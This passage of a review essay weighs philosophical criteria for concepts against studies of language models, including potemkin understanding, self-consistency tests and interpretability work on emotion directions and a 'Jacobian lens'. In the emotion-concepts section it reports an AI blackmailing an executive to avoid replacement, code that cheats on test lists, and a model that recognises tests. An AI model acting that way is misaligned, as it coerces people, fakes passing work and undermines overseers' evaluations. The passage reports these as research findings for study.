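But fine-tuning may reward answers that people believe are accurate, even when they aren't. Suppose the raters are wrong about 10 questions out of 100. A state that tracks the truth will earn the reward on 90 questions, while a state that tracks the raters' beliefs will earn it on all 100, so training will favour the second state. If the model then repeats one of the raters' misconceptions, that state has done what training selected it to do, so by the functional standard it hasn't misrepresented anything. This problem is smaller when training checks answers against the facts, for instance by running a program that the model has written. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that the contents of a model's states may be "alien" and not correspond to human concepts.

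Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the connection between representations and the world is what matters, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary objected that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as the one that keeps an oven at a set temperature, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. This is a good reason not to treat a function as sufficient for a concept. The objection is less of a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière, who claim only that some of a model's states are about things in the world, and say that this doesn't imply understanding or a mind.

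Donald Davidson thought that thinkers must understand that they can be wrong. If a woman believes she has a coin in her pocket and is surprised to find the pocket empty, she realises that her belief was false. To do this, she needs the concept of a belief and the idea of a truth that doesn't depend on what she believes. A dog that barks up the wrong tree may give up and run elsewhere, but Davidson would deny that it thinks it was wrong. His requirement also seems to exclude two-year-olds, who use the word "dog" long before they can explain that someone has a false belief. The requirement is hard to test in language models, since a model could write "I was wrong" simply because people often write this when challenged.

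### Allen's criteria for animals

Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, proposed a test that doesn't depend on language. He argued that it is reasonable to attribute a concept of X to an animal that

- systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs,
- can detect some of its own errors in discriminating them, and
- can learn to discriminate better because it detects those errors.

Allen offered these criteria as good evidence that something has a concept, not as a definition of having one. He compared them to finding a victim's blood on someone's socks, which is good evidence that the person is a murderer but has nothing to do with what it means to be one.

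Detecting its own error is some evidence that an animal has a concept, because the animal must compare its response with something other than the perception that caused it. The ants that Allen and Hauser discussed can't do this, since the smell of oleic acid is their only sign that a nestmate is dead. If the smell's function is to guide them to corpses, a worker that carries off a living nestmate because it smells of the acid has made an error, but the worker has no way to detect it.

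Vervet monkeys are a more promising case. They have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Young vervets sometimes give the wrong call but improve with age. The philosopher Achim Stephan thinks vervets seem to meet Allen's criteria. But a young monkey might improve without detecting its own errors, because adults respond to its correct calls and ignore the others. Allen acknowledged that nobody had thoroughly investigated whether animals detect their own errors and learn from them.

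When a neural network is trained, an algorithm outside the network compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights. The network gets better at discriminating, but this doesn't show that it can detect its own errors. A better test is to let a trained model answer, ask it to review its answer without telling it whether the answer was right, and see whether it rejects its wrong answers more often than its right ones. To test Allen's last criterion, researchers would also have to see whether the review improves the model's answers to new examples.

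### Models that define a concept and misapply it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They first ask why a short exam is a good test of what a person understands. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that assigns 1 to the examples it accepts and 0 to the rest, and call the correct interpretation *f*\*. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so a small set of questions, which the paper calls a keystone, can rule out all the usual misunderstandings.

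Suppose a haiku is any three-line poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and people misunderstand this in only two ways: some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem about nature is a haiku. A 5-7-5 poem about a bus is then a keystone, because only people who understand the concept will accept it as a haiku. But a language model might accept it because it accepts every three-line poem. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but its interpretation of the concept is not the correct one, *f*\*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

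"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" used definitions as its first test of understanding. It asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and their definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it was given three further tasks on that concept.

| Task | Example | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
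|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | About 27.5% |
| Generate | Construct a game in which a certain player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a poem so that it is a haiku | 40% |

The paper's classification result of 0.55 is twice the models' error rate. Guessing would get half the answers wrong, so the researchers doubled the rate to make 1 mean guessing. Even on this task, then, the models were right almost three quarters of the time. Performance also varied between models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23 per cent of the generation tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62 per cent.

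These results show that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept. It is less certain that they show a difference between models and people. Mancoridis and colleagues argued that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes, but they supported this with examples of the models' errors rather than scores from human participants. Some of these examples are convincing, but other tasks look hard for people too. For the psychological biases, models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well miss it in a long complaint about a relative.

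Mancoridis and colleagues also considered the objection that giving a definition is too easy a keystone. They simulated larger keystones that also required several correct classifications, and counted a model as understanding the concept if it then answered ten more questions correctly. The larger keystones helped only modestly, but requiring ten correct answers out of ten is strict. A model that answers each question correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, gets all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

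### Rejecting one's own answers

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then acknowledged that they didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues used a similar procedure to measure what they call incoherence. They asked a model for an example (or a non-example) of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether its output was an example. They again doubled the rate of disagreement, so a score of 1 would correspond to random guessing. The average score was 0.22, but GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini 0.03.

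Mancoridis and colleagues take disagreement as a sign that a model has conflicting notions of the same concept. By Allen's criteria, though, GPT-4o's response to its own lines could count as evidence that it has the concept, because it detected an error. Another of their examples is more clearly a failure, because a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins and then rejected its own answer.

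Suppose three models each write 100 examples of slant rhymes, 70 correct and 30 wrong, and then judge their own examples.

| Model | Correct examples rejected | Wrong examples rejected | Incoherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 0.6 |
| B | 21 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 0 |

Model A detects all its errors. Model B rejects 30 per cent of its examples whether they are right or wrong, so its rejections are unrelated to its errors. Both models have the same incoherence score. Model C has a perfect score but detects no errors. To tell these models apart, researchers need to know independently which examples were correct.

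*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether a model's later judgements agreed with its answers. It covered ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The study extends the incoherence test but doesn't repeat the comparison between defining and using a concept. Its twelve tests covered 491 concepts and produced 3,951 results. In one test, a model changed a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, then tried to answer the changed question. In others, the model wrote an explanation or an example, then judged whether its text met the original request.

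They adjusted the scores for chance. If a model agrees with itself in a proportion *C* of cases and chance alone would produce agreement in a proportion *p*, its score is

(*C* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

A model that agrees with itself 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no test scores 0.6. The average score was 0.89 when models judged examples they had written to be valid, but 0.67 for examples they had written to be invalid, so newer models can still disagree with themselves about a concept. Some of this disagreement is noise. When the researchers repeated 200 of the tests five times each, about 8 per cent of the results differed from the most common result for that test.

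A model that tends to say yes when asked whether its output meets a request will often agree with itself, like Model C, so a high score is also hard to interpret. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistent use of a concept. They also let each model name the concept that a question relied on, so models given the same question may have been tested on different concepts.

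They then compared consistency with a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models made more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for performance on a medical exam. In their statistical model, an increase of 0.1 in the consistency score multiplied the odds of a mistake by about 1.12. But this association comes from comparing only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes about that concept.

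Much of the association came from one test, which checked whether a model would endorse a correct answer that it had supported with incomplete reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig compare such an answer to medical advice that is broadly correct but leaves out a safety warning. A model that approves this advice when it reviews its own work is consistent, but it has missed the error. Consistency alone is therefore poor evidence that a model meets Allen's criteria.

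### No concept, a different concept, or a faulty performance

A model that defines haiku correctly but misclassifies poems might lack the concept, have a different concept, or have the right concept and apply it badly. Linguists similarly distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge. For example, people make grammatical mistakes when they are tired, even though they still know the grammar.

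This distinction lets a defender protect any claim that a system has a concept from counterevidence by attributing every failure to performance. Allen raised this problem in *Animal concepts* (1998) when he asked what empirical content there is in the claim that a concept can keep its meaning when an animal's dispositions change. One answer is that the three explanations predict different patterns of error.

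If a model has a different concept from the one being tested, its errors should follow a rule. For example, a model that thinks a haiku has the pattern 5-8-5 should write 5-8-5 poems, accept them from others, and reject correct haikus. If it has the right concept but counts syllables badly, it should do worse on words whose syllables are hard to count and improve when given the counts. Language models could plausibly have this problem, because they process tokens, which need not match syllables or sounds. If the model has no concept of a haiku, no single rule should predict its answers, supplying the counts should help little, and correcting one answer should have little effect on the others.

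GPT-4o's answers often contradicted each other, so its errors probably do not all come from one stable but different concept. DeepSeek-R1's answers were almost always consistent, with an incoherence score of 0.04, yet it misclassified about 24 per cent of examples and failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks. Those results fit a stable misunderstanding better, but they also fit a persistent difficulty with some step in the tasks, such as counting syllables. The comparison is only suggestive because the tests used different examples.

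Psychologists face the same choice when they study children and patients. After a brain injury, someone may be unable to name a comb but still use it correctly, which suggests that they have lost access to the word but not the concept. If they also try to eat with the comb and sort it with the cutlery, it becomes more likely that they have lost knowledge of what a comb is. Telling these cases apart requires testing the same item in several ways, as Mancoridis and colleagues did with the concepts they studied.

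*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a talk from January 2026, proposes evaluating AI systems with methods from research on animals, children and patients. The speaker suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. The potemkin results fit this suggestion. The models defined almost every concept correctly and often misapplied it, whereas children can usually recognise dogs long before they can define the word "dog". The talk also suggests that such patterns may reveal aspects of human concepts that earlier research overlooked. For example, we may have assumed that someone who can explain a concept can also use it, because the two abilities so often go together in people.

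## Whether concepts need perception and stored knowledge

Someone who has only read about lavender can define the word and might find the plant with a guidebook. A gardener who grows it can also picture a bush by the front door, remember its scent and imagine picking the flowers. The gardener knows more, but philosophers disagree about whether she also has a concept that the reader lacks. Their answers affect what we should say about language models, which learn mostly from text.

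### Concepts as labels

Psychologists have mostly studied how people classify things in front of them. But Shea (2022) points out in *Concepts as plug & play devices* that thinking can also begin with a thought. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) gives the example of someone who wonders whether a chair they saw earlier will fit in their car.

To form this thought, the person combines concepts such as CHAIR and MY CAR, which call up images of the chair and the space inside the car. The person then imagines turning the chair different ways, using systems that normally guide vision and movement. If the imagined chair goes in, they classify the result under the concept FITS and can reason from that to decide to buy the chair. They never have to put the shapes of the chair and the car into words.

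Shea holds that a concept is a label in working memory, the limited store of items that a person can hold in mind and manipulate at once. The label doesn't have to resemble what it stands for, so the person can combine it with any other label. It also gives access to stored facts, images, movements and feelings. Shea calls concepts plug-and-play devices with two plugs, one connecting to the other concepts in a thought and the other to systems that specialise in such things as vision, movement or emotion.

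Machery counts the stored information as the concept. Shea separates the label from the information, partly because brain damage can affect how people use information without destroying it. People with semantic dementia lose the information, so when they see a picture of a cup, they can't say what it is called, what to do with it or much else about it. People with impaired semantic control do badly on similar tests, but they still have much of the information and struggle to use it. Cues help them, and distractions easily mislead them. This is good evidence that storing information and using it are different, though Machery could accept that and still call the stored information the concept.

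Labels can also combine to produce images of unfamiliar things. In a 2013 experiment by Barron and colleagues, people imagined new foods such as tea jelly. At first they activated separate sensory representations of tea and jelly, but after enough practice they could imagine the combination directly. How the labels combine also matters. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" use the same concepts but produce different images. Shea tentatively suggests that each concept limits what the others call up. For example, GREEN calls up different shades with LEAF than with SEA, and in "dog bites man", DOG calls up only images of dogs doing something.

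Shea doesn't think any single part of this process is unique to people. Some animals simulate routes before they take them, and computers can plan many more steps ahead than people. He thinks people stand out, at least for now, because their concepts connect general reasoning with these specialised simulations.

Machery (2026), in a review also called *Concepts at the Interface*, asks what connects a label to its information. Thinking about cats can make someone picture a cat or think about poetry. Shea wants to count only the picture, because he says that the information under a label has to characterise the thing and not merely be associated with it. For example, the information under SALT may include that salt is savoury, but not that it goes with pepper. Machery replies that it is unclear what makes a stored movement "about" cats, and that almost anything could be relevant to some thought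 about them. But if everything that CAT can bring to mind counts, the label no longer picks out any particular body of information.

This matters for Shea's way of counting concepts. He counts labels that a person uses on different occasions as the same concept if they connect to the same store of information, which can persist while its contents gradually change. We can't apply this rule without knowing what the connection is. The rule would be even harder to apply to a language model, where the word "cat" can affect the probability of almost every word that follows. Researchers would need a way to separate the model's information about cats from everything else that the word influences.

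### Fisher's objection and current systems

Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, uses Shea's theory to argue that language models lack concepts. When she asked ChatGPT about planting lavender by a front door, it gave a helpful list of pros and cons. A person might answer by imagining how the plant would look and how the bees would sound. Fisher argues that a language model can't simulate seeing, smelling or picking lavender, because it has no sensory or motor systems. She adds that models seem to have nothing like long-term memory, because they generate a probable continuation of each prompt afresh instead of recalling facts about lavender. She leaves open whether they can reason abstractly.

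Fisher's premise about the senses is now false for many systems. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, accepted photographs in 2024. In his reply to her, Shea mentions video as another possible input and says a model connected to a robot might count as using sensorimotor knowledge. Fisher is still right that an ordinary chatbot can't smell or pick anything.

But a model must do more than accept pictures to pass her test. A model that names the plant in a photograph goes from a picture to a word, while in a simulation, a thought about lavender has to produce something like a picture, which the thinker uses to reach a conclusion. Researchers could look for simulation by describing a chair and a car to a model without showing it either one. It would be evidence of a simulation if the model's activations encoded both shapes and altering the chair's encoded shape changed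 the model's answer in the right way.

The premise about memory is weaker, because generating an answer afresh doesn't rule out recall. People also compose a new sentence each time they recall a fact. Meng and colleagues' Eiffel Tower edits, which carried over to paraphrased questions, suggest that a model stores something in its weights and retrieves it for many different prompts.

Many chatbots can also search documents or notes from earlier conversations. A separate program finds the relevant passages and copies them into the prompt. This gives the system a record that lasts and can change, like Shea's stores of information. But Shea contrasts his labels with the pointers in computer programs, which give the address of information that the computer must fetch before using. In his theory, the visual system can manipulate an image of the chair where it is stored. Search works more like a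 pointer, and it usually supplies only more text. It therefore addresses Fisher's point about memory, but it doesn't give the model what Shea's theory describes.

Shea also questions whether a system needs senses to have a sensory representation. In his example, a language model has learned from text how similar the colours are to one another, so its activation for orange might lie between those for red and yellow and far from the one for blue. Shea asks whether the model would then have a specialised representation of colour in which it could run simulations. He leaves the question open because it isn't clear what makes a computation count as a sensory simulation. At a minimum, the model would have to use this arrangement of activations, for instance to work out which of two unfamiliar shades is closer to a third. Otherwise the arrangement would be like the last letter in the toy network,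 which a probe could read but the network didn't use.

Shea allows several definitions of "concept", so he doesn't insist that a system needs plug-and-play abilities to have concepts. But he thinks that lacking these abilities makes current chatbots deeply different from people. People can also combine images, feelings and facts into one overall representation of a situation. Shea says AI systems might acquire this ability soon, or it might be far beyond them.

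### What models learn from text

Researchers can partly measure how much people's knowledge of ordinary things depends on the senses. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the matching word, in this case "moon". They mainly studied LLaMA3-70B, a model trained only to predict text, and treated its activations for each description as its representation of the concept.

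Each prompt began with one or more solved examples. The model gave exactly the intended word 79.5 per cent of the time with one example and 89.5 per cent of the time with 24. To test whether the model was only looking up answers, the researchers gave it an example that paired the description it was about to see with a wrong label, such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As the researchers added correct examples of other concepts, the model gave the right word more often.

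They then used the activations to predict people's judgements about the same things. For comparison, they tested FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector.

| What people judged | Result using LLaMA3-70B | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| How similar two words' meanings are | Correlation of 0.78 | 0.46 with FastText |
| Which of three objects is the odd one out | 52.4% predicted correctly | 43.5% with FastText; people's own agreement sets a limit of 67.7% |
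| Which category an object belongs to | 90.6% predicted correctly | 77.9% with FastText |
| Where things fall on a scale, such as animals by speed | Median correlation of 0.82 over 52 scales | 0.95 between two halves of the human ratings |

Guessing would find the odd one out a third of the time, so the model got a little over halfway from guessing to the limit. That is a good result for a model that had never seen a picture, since people chose by looking at pictures. The model's predictions were worst where people had relied on colour or texture.

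The researchers also used existing recordings of brain activity from three people looking at pictures of the objects. For each small region of the brain, they fitted a formula that predicted its response from the model's activations. The predictions succeeded in many visual areas, especially those that respond to categories such as faces or places. In the areas that process an image first, a representation built from people's similarity judgements explained more of the activity than the model's activations did. Like a probe, such a formula shows that the activations carry information about the brain's responses, but not that the model and the brain use that information in the same way.

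Xu, Zhang and colleagues also tested 66 other models. The more closely the relations among a model's concepts matched those in LLaMA3-70B, the better the model tended to do on tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. Larger models with more training data tended to have both the similar structure and the better scores, so the correlation doesn't show that the structure caused the scores. The researchers acknowledge that models don't necessarily use these representations when they write ordinary text.

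A second study found a larger gap between models and people by asking models for ratings directly. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. These included how exciting or calming a word is, and how much people experience a thing through smell or through movements of the torso. The human ratings came from two surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500.

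The researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people and how well those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Kind of scale | Comparisons where the model did as well as a person |
|---|---|
| Not about a particular sense or movement | 16 of 28 |
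| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. Unlike GPT-3.5, it was trained on images as well as text, and its gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision explained about 70 per cent of the variation in these gains. The figure was about 26 per cent for the gains of Gemini, which was also trained on images, over PaLM, which wasn't. Training on images is a plausible explanation, but the models in each pair differed in other ways. The companies hadn't published enough detail to separate the causes, and all four models are now old.

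Movement may be the hardest area because people seldom write about it. Few texts mention what someone's torso does when they pick a flower. Alternatively, people's knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than their knowledge of colour depends on having eyes.

### Why agreement doesn't show a shared concept

Researchers often compare a model with people by checking whether both treat the same pairs of things as similar. But two systems can match perfectly on this test and still represent different things. Suppose a person's representations of red, yellow, green and blue lie in that order at the corners of a square. Suppose also that a model's "red" representation responds to yellow things, its "yellow" to green things, its "green" to blue things and its "blue" to red things. These also form a square in the same order, so the distance between any two labels is the same for the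 model as for the person. Such a swap is less likely to go undetected with real colours, which are less symmetrical, or when thousands of concepts are compared. But a high average match can still hide large differences in particular concepts.

Agreement in ratings also doesn't show how a model produced them. GPT-4's ratings of how much people experience things through touch agreed with individual people's ratings at least as well as those people's ratings agreed with each other, but GPT-4 had never touched anything. It could have learned from text that people stroke velvet and handle clay, which would be enough to give good ratings even if it couldn't simulate how either feels.

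Disagreement is equally hard to interpret. A vet and a small child would describe dogs very differently, but when the child says the dog is in the garden, the vet knows what kind of animal to look for. The philosopher Patrick Butlin therefore separates what a concept refers to from a thinker's conception, the information the thinker connects with it. He argues that a machine could share our concepts even if its conceptions were very different from ours. Shea's theory includes no test for this, because his rule for counting concepts applies only within one thinker.

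### Words for things one has never perceived

Butlin's main example is a medical chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do, but has never seen a rash. To have the concept RASH, it must be able to represent rashes and to recombine that representation with others, as the generality constraint requires. In Butlin's view, what a system represents depends on its function. The chatbot can do its job well only if it keeps track of patients' symptoms, so some of its internal states would have the function of carrying information about rashes. GPT-3's function was only to continue texts, so Butlin thinks it represented the word "rash" but not rashes.

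GPT-3 could also answer many trivia questions, but Butlin says this is because likely sentences are often true. He expected it to repeat common misconceptions too, since those are also likely sentences. Developers now train chatbots further to give accurate and helpful answers, so by Butlin's reasoning many current systems may be closer to the medical chatbot than to GPT-3. This again depends on how often the people who rate the answers are right.

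Butlin relies on social externalism to argue that the chatbot's concept refers to the same thing as ours. On this view, what a person's concepts refer to can depend on how other people use words. In an example by Tyler Burge, a man suspects that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints, but he can be wrong about arthritis only if his concept refers to it. On one version of social externalism, his concept refers to arthritis because he would let doctors correct him. Butlin thinks that a chatbot could defer to people in the same way. For example, a good chatbot that called a drawing in marker pen a tattoo would change how it used the word if a patient corrected it.

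Researchers could test a model for this kind of deference, but they should include some false corrections. Burge's patient defers to doctors, not to everyone. A model that accepts every correction defers to whoever spoke last, so its use of "arthritis" won't reliably match what experts mean by the word.

People share concepts of things they have never perceived. Helen Keller was deaf and blind from infancy, but she earned a degree and became an author. It would be odd to say that she didn't understand the word "red". Similarly, the athlete Zion Clark was born without legs, but he can certainly understand a report that someone kicked the winning penalty. This seems to count against the view that the concept of kicking depends on the body, which some researchers hold because reading the word "kick" activates areas of the brain that control leg movements.

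Some philosophers would answer that there is another concept of red, which only people who have seen the colour can have. Butlin doubts that this concept exists, and adds that even if it does, someone without it could still understand "rashes are typically red" using the concept they do have.

Keller and Clark show that someone can share a concept without the sense or body part most closely connected with it. But Keller could touch and smell things, and Clark can move his arms, so they don't show that a thinker could share concepts without any senses or any body. Butlin accepts that a chatbot's conception of red might differ from most people's more than Keller's did. His case for chatbots therefore depends on social externalism. If deferring to other people is enough to determine what a concept refers to, it doesn't matter how much experience is missing.

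Keller is also a problem for Fisher's test if it requires every concept to call up the sensory information that most people connect with it. She couldn't picture a red thing, so she would have failed the test for RED. Fisher could instead require that a concept call up some perceptual information, such as the feel of things that Keller knew to be red. A model trained only on text would probably still fail, unless Shea's colour space counts as perceptual. A model that accepts images as input might pass for RED and LAVENDER, if researchers could show that it uses visual information about these colours even when it isn't given an image.

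## Three published claims about language models, tested against the criteria

Helen Keller could understand "red" without having seen it, and a language model might similarly have the concept of desperation without ever being desperate. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic claimed that Claude has emotion concepts that influence its behavior. In May, a University of Toronto group claimed that seven smaller models infer concepts such as ambition and envy. In July, another Anthropic team claimed that Claude reasons with a small set of representations that it can put into words. The criteria that the evidence meets differ greatly from one claim to the next.

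### Desperation in stories, blackmail and code

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started with 171 emotion words. For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. People checked only ten stories for each of thirty emotions. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions, which gave one direction per word. They then removed from these directions the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

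The directions respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one prompt, a user has taken some of the painkiller Tylenol, feels great and wants more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a change of one digit, increased the activation along the "terrified" direction in the later layers. A detector for frightening words would respond almost identically to both doses.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers first asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating. Steering along "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering along "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises the chance that the model picks an activity over an equally rated one from 50 to about 77 per cent.

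Two further tests examined misconduct. In the first, an AI system at a fictional company learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognised such tests so well that it never blackmailed anyone. In the second, the model has to write code that adds up a list of numbers faster than is possible for lists in general. It can cheat with a formula that works on the test lists but not on all lists. The steering strength was 5 per cent of the typical length of an activation.

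| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

This works like the transfer test for dogs. The researchers found the "desperate" direction using stories about desperate characters, and it also changed how the model handled a failed software test. We would not expect this if the model had separate mechanisms for stories, blackmail and code. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. Strong steering towards "angry" changed the kind of misconduct, and the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat.

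But the "desperate" and "calm" results are not independent. The "calm" direction lowers the probability of words such as "desperate", so steering towards one is partly steering away from the other. A single direction for something like urgency might have produced similar results.

The number of emotion concepts is also uncertain. The figure of 171 is the number of words on the researchers' list, and near-synonyms have similar directions. Two dimensions, which roughly match how pleasant and how intense people find each emotion, account for 41 per cent of the variation among the directions. Sofroniew and colleagues give no rule for when two words share a concept. In dialogues, they also found two directions for each emotion, one for whoever is speaking and one for the other party. The two are nearly at right angles, so counting by vehicle gives two concepts of desperation. The model reuses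 much the same direction for the present speaker whether that speaker is the user, Claude or an unnamed person, but it doesn't have a single structure for everybody's desperation.

There is some evidence of recombination. In 16 scenarios, the text gave two people different emotions and later referred to each person again. At each reference, the direction for that person's emotion became active, while the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low. This suggests that the model can assign the same emotion to different people. A causal test would swap the two emotions and check whether the model's answers about the two people also swapped.

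The results for negation are harder to reconcile with the idea that these directions are concepts. When a user says that they are *not* feeling an emotion, activation along that emotion's direction falls to nearly zero in the later layers. But a person who thinks that a friend isn't sad is using the concept SAD. If the model represented SAD only with this direction, the direction would have to stay active. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the upcoming text. That explains the result, but then something else must represent SAD in the negated thought.

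Their main claim is that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion and that depend on representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. Having functional emotions goes well beyond being able to write emotional text, and also beyond having the concepts, since someone can think about fear without being afraid. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters felt, expressed or hid 15 emotions. It was right up to 83 per cent of the time on held-out dialogues, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so they did not count the classifier's accuracy as evidence of such a state.

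The published criticism concerns emotions more than concepts. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the results with findings from neuroscience. It objects that human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas Claude's representations are consistent. It also objects that these representations alter the model's output but do not reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. These objections count against calling the representations emotions, but not against calling them concepts, because we would expect a concept of fear to be fairly stable.

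Claude's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the steering experiments on the same model. Zou and colleagues had already found emotion directions in other language models and steered with them. Zhang and Zhong had also found that similar emotions cluster. These results support the general finding but not the specific figures for blackmail and cheating.

### The spider that the prompt doesn't mention

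Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did not start from a list of concepts. They took every token in Claude's vocabulary and calculated which direction in each layer makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. To do this, they measured how a tiny change in an activation *h*ₗ at layer *l* affects the final layer, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

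*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*ₗ.

Combining *J*ₗ with the matrix that turns the final layer's output into token scores gives one vector for each token. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to output "spider" from the effects of any one sentence. Each vector is already labeled by its token, so nobody has to infer a description from examples.

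They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The vector for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped "spider" with "ant". If an activation has the coordinates *c*ₛ and *c*ₐ along the two vectors *v*ₛ and *v*ₐ, the swap gives

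*h*′ = *h* + (*c*ₐ − *c*ₛ)*v*ₛ + (*c*ₛ − *c*ₐ)*v*ₐ.

The swap would turn an activation with 4 units of "spider" and half a unit of "ant" into one with half a unit of "spider" and 4 of "ant", and change nothing else. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Because the model's own activation determines the size of the swap, this is better evidence of how the model normally works than steering at many times the usual strength.

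On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku and 70 per cent in Sonnet and Opus. The "spider" vector might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. But swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number.

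A further control tested which information about a concept the model uses. The researchers made a second set of vectors for the unspoken concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each vector into a part made up of lens vectors, which accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer to the predicted one on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the researchers kept the concept's lens coordinates at their original values. A probe could presumably read "spider" from the remainder too, but the model's answer depends mainly on the lens part.

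These experiments meet the criterion of causal use better than those in the other two papers. Gurnee and colleagues also used passages in Spanish to test whether one structure handles everything to do with a concept. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" and gave the model several tasks.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
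| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

Evans's damage test uses the same reasoning, and here it shows that the model's abilities fall into two groups. One structure supports answering questions about Spanish, and something else supports writing it. The results were similar across eight passages. Someone who says that Claude has *the* concept of Spanish may mean either group of abilities, or both. The division makes some sense, because people can also speak a language fluently without thinking about which language it is.

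The test of recombination used the same swap with different questions. Prompts about France asked for its capital, its language and its continent, and the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way each time. If the model represented France differently for each question, a single swap shouldn't change all the answers. The researchers tried 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words, possibly because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because its representation of "three" doesn't match the vector for the token.

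In Evans's terms, this is evidence that one state for *a* contributes to *a*F, *a*G and *a*H, at least for countries. It doesn't show that the model can distinguish Dave being taller than Cathy from Cathy being taller than Dave. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens produces an unordered list. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the list doesn't show how the model relates them.

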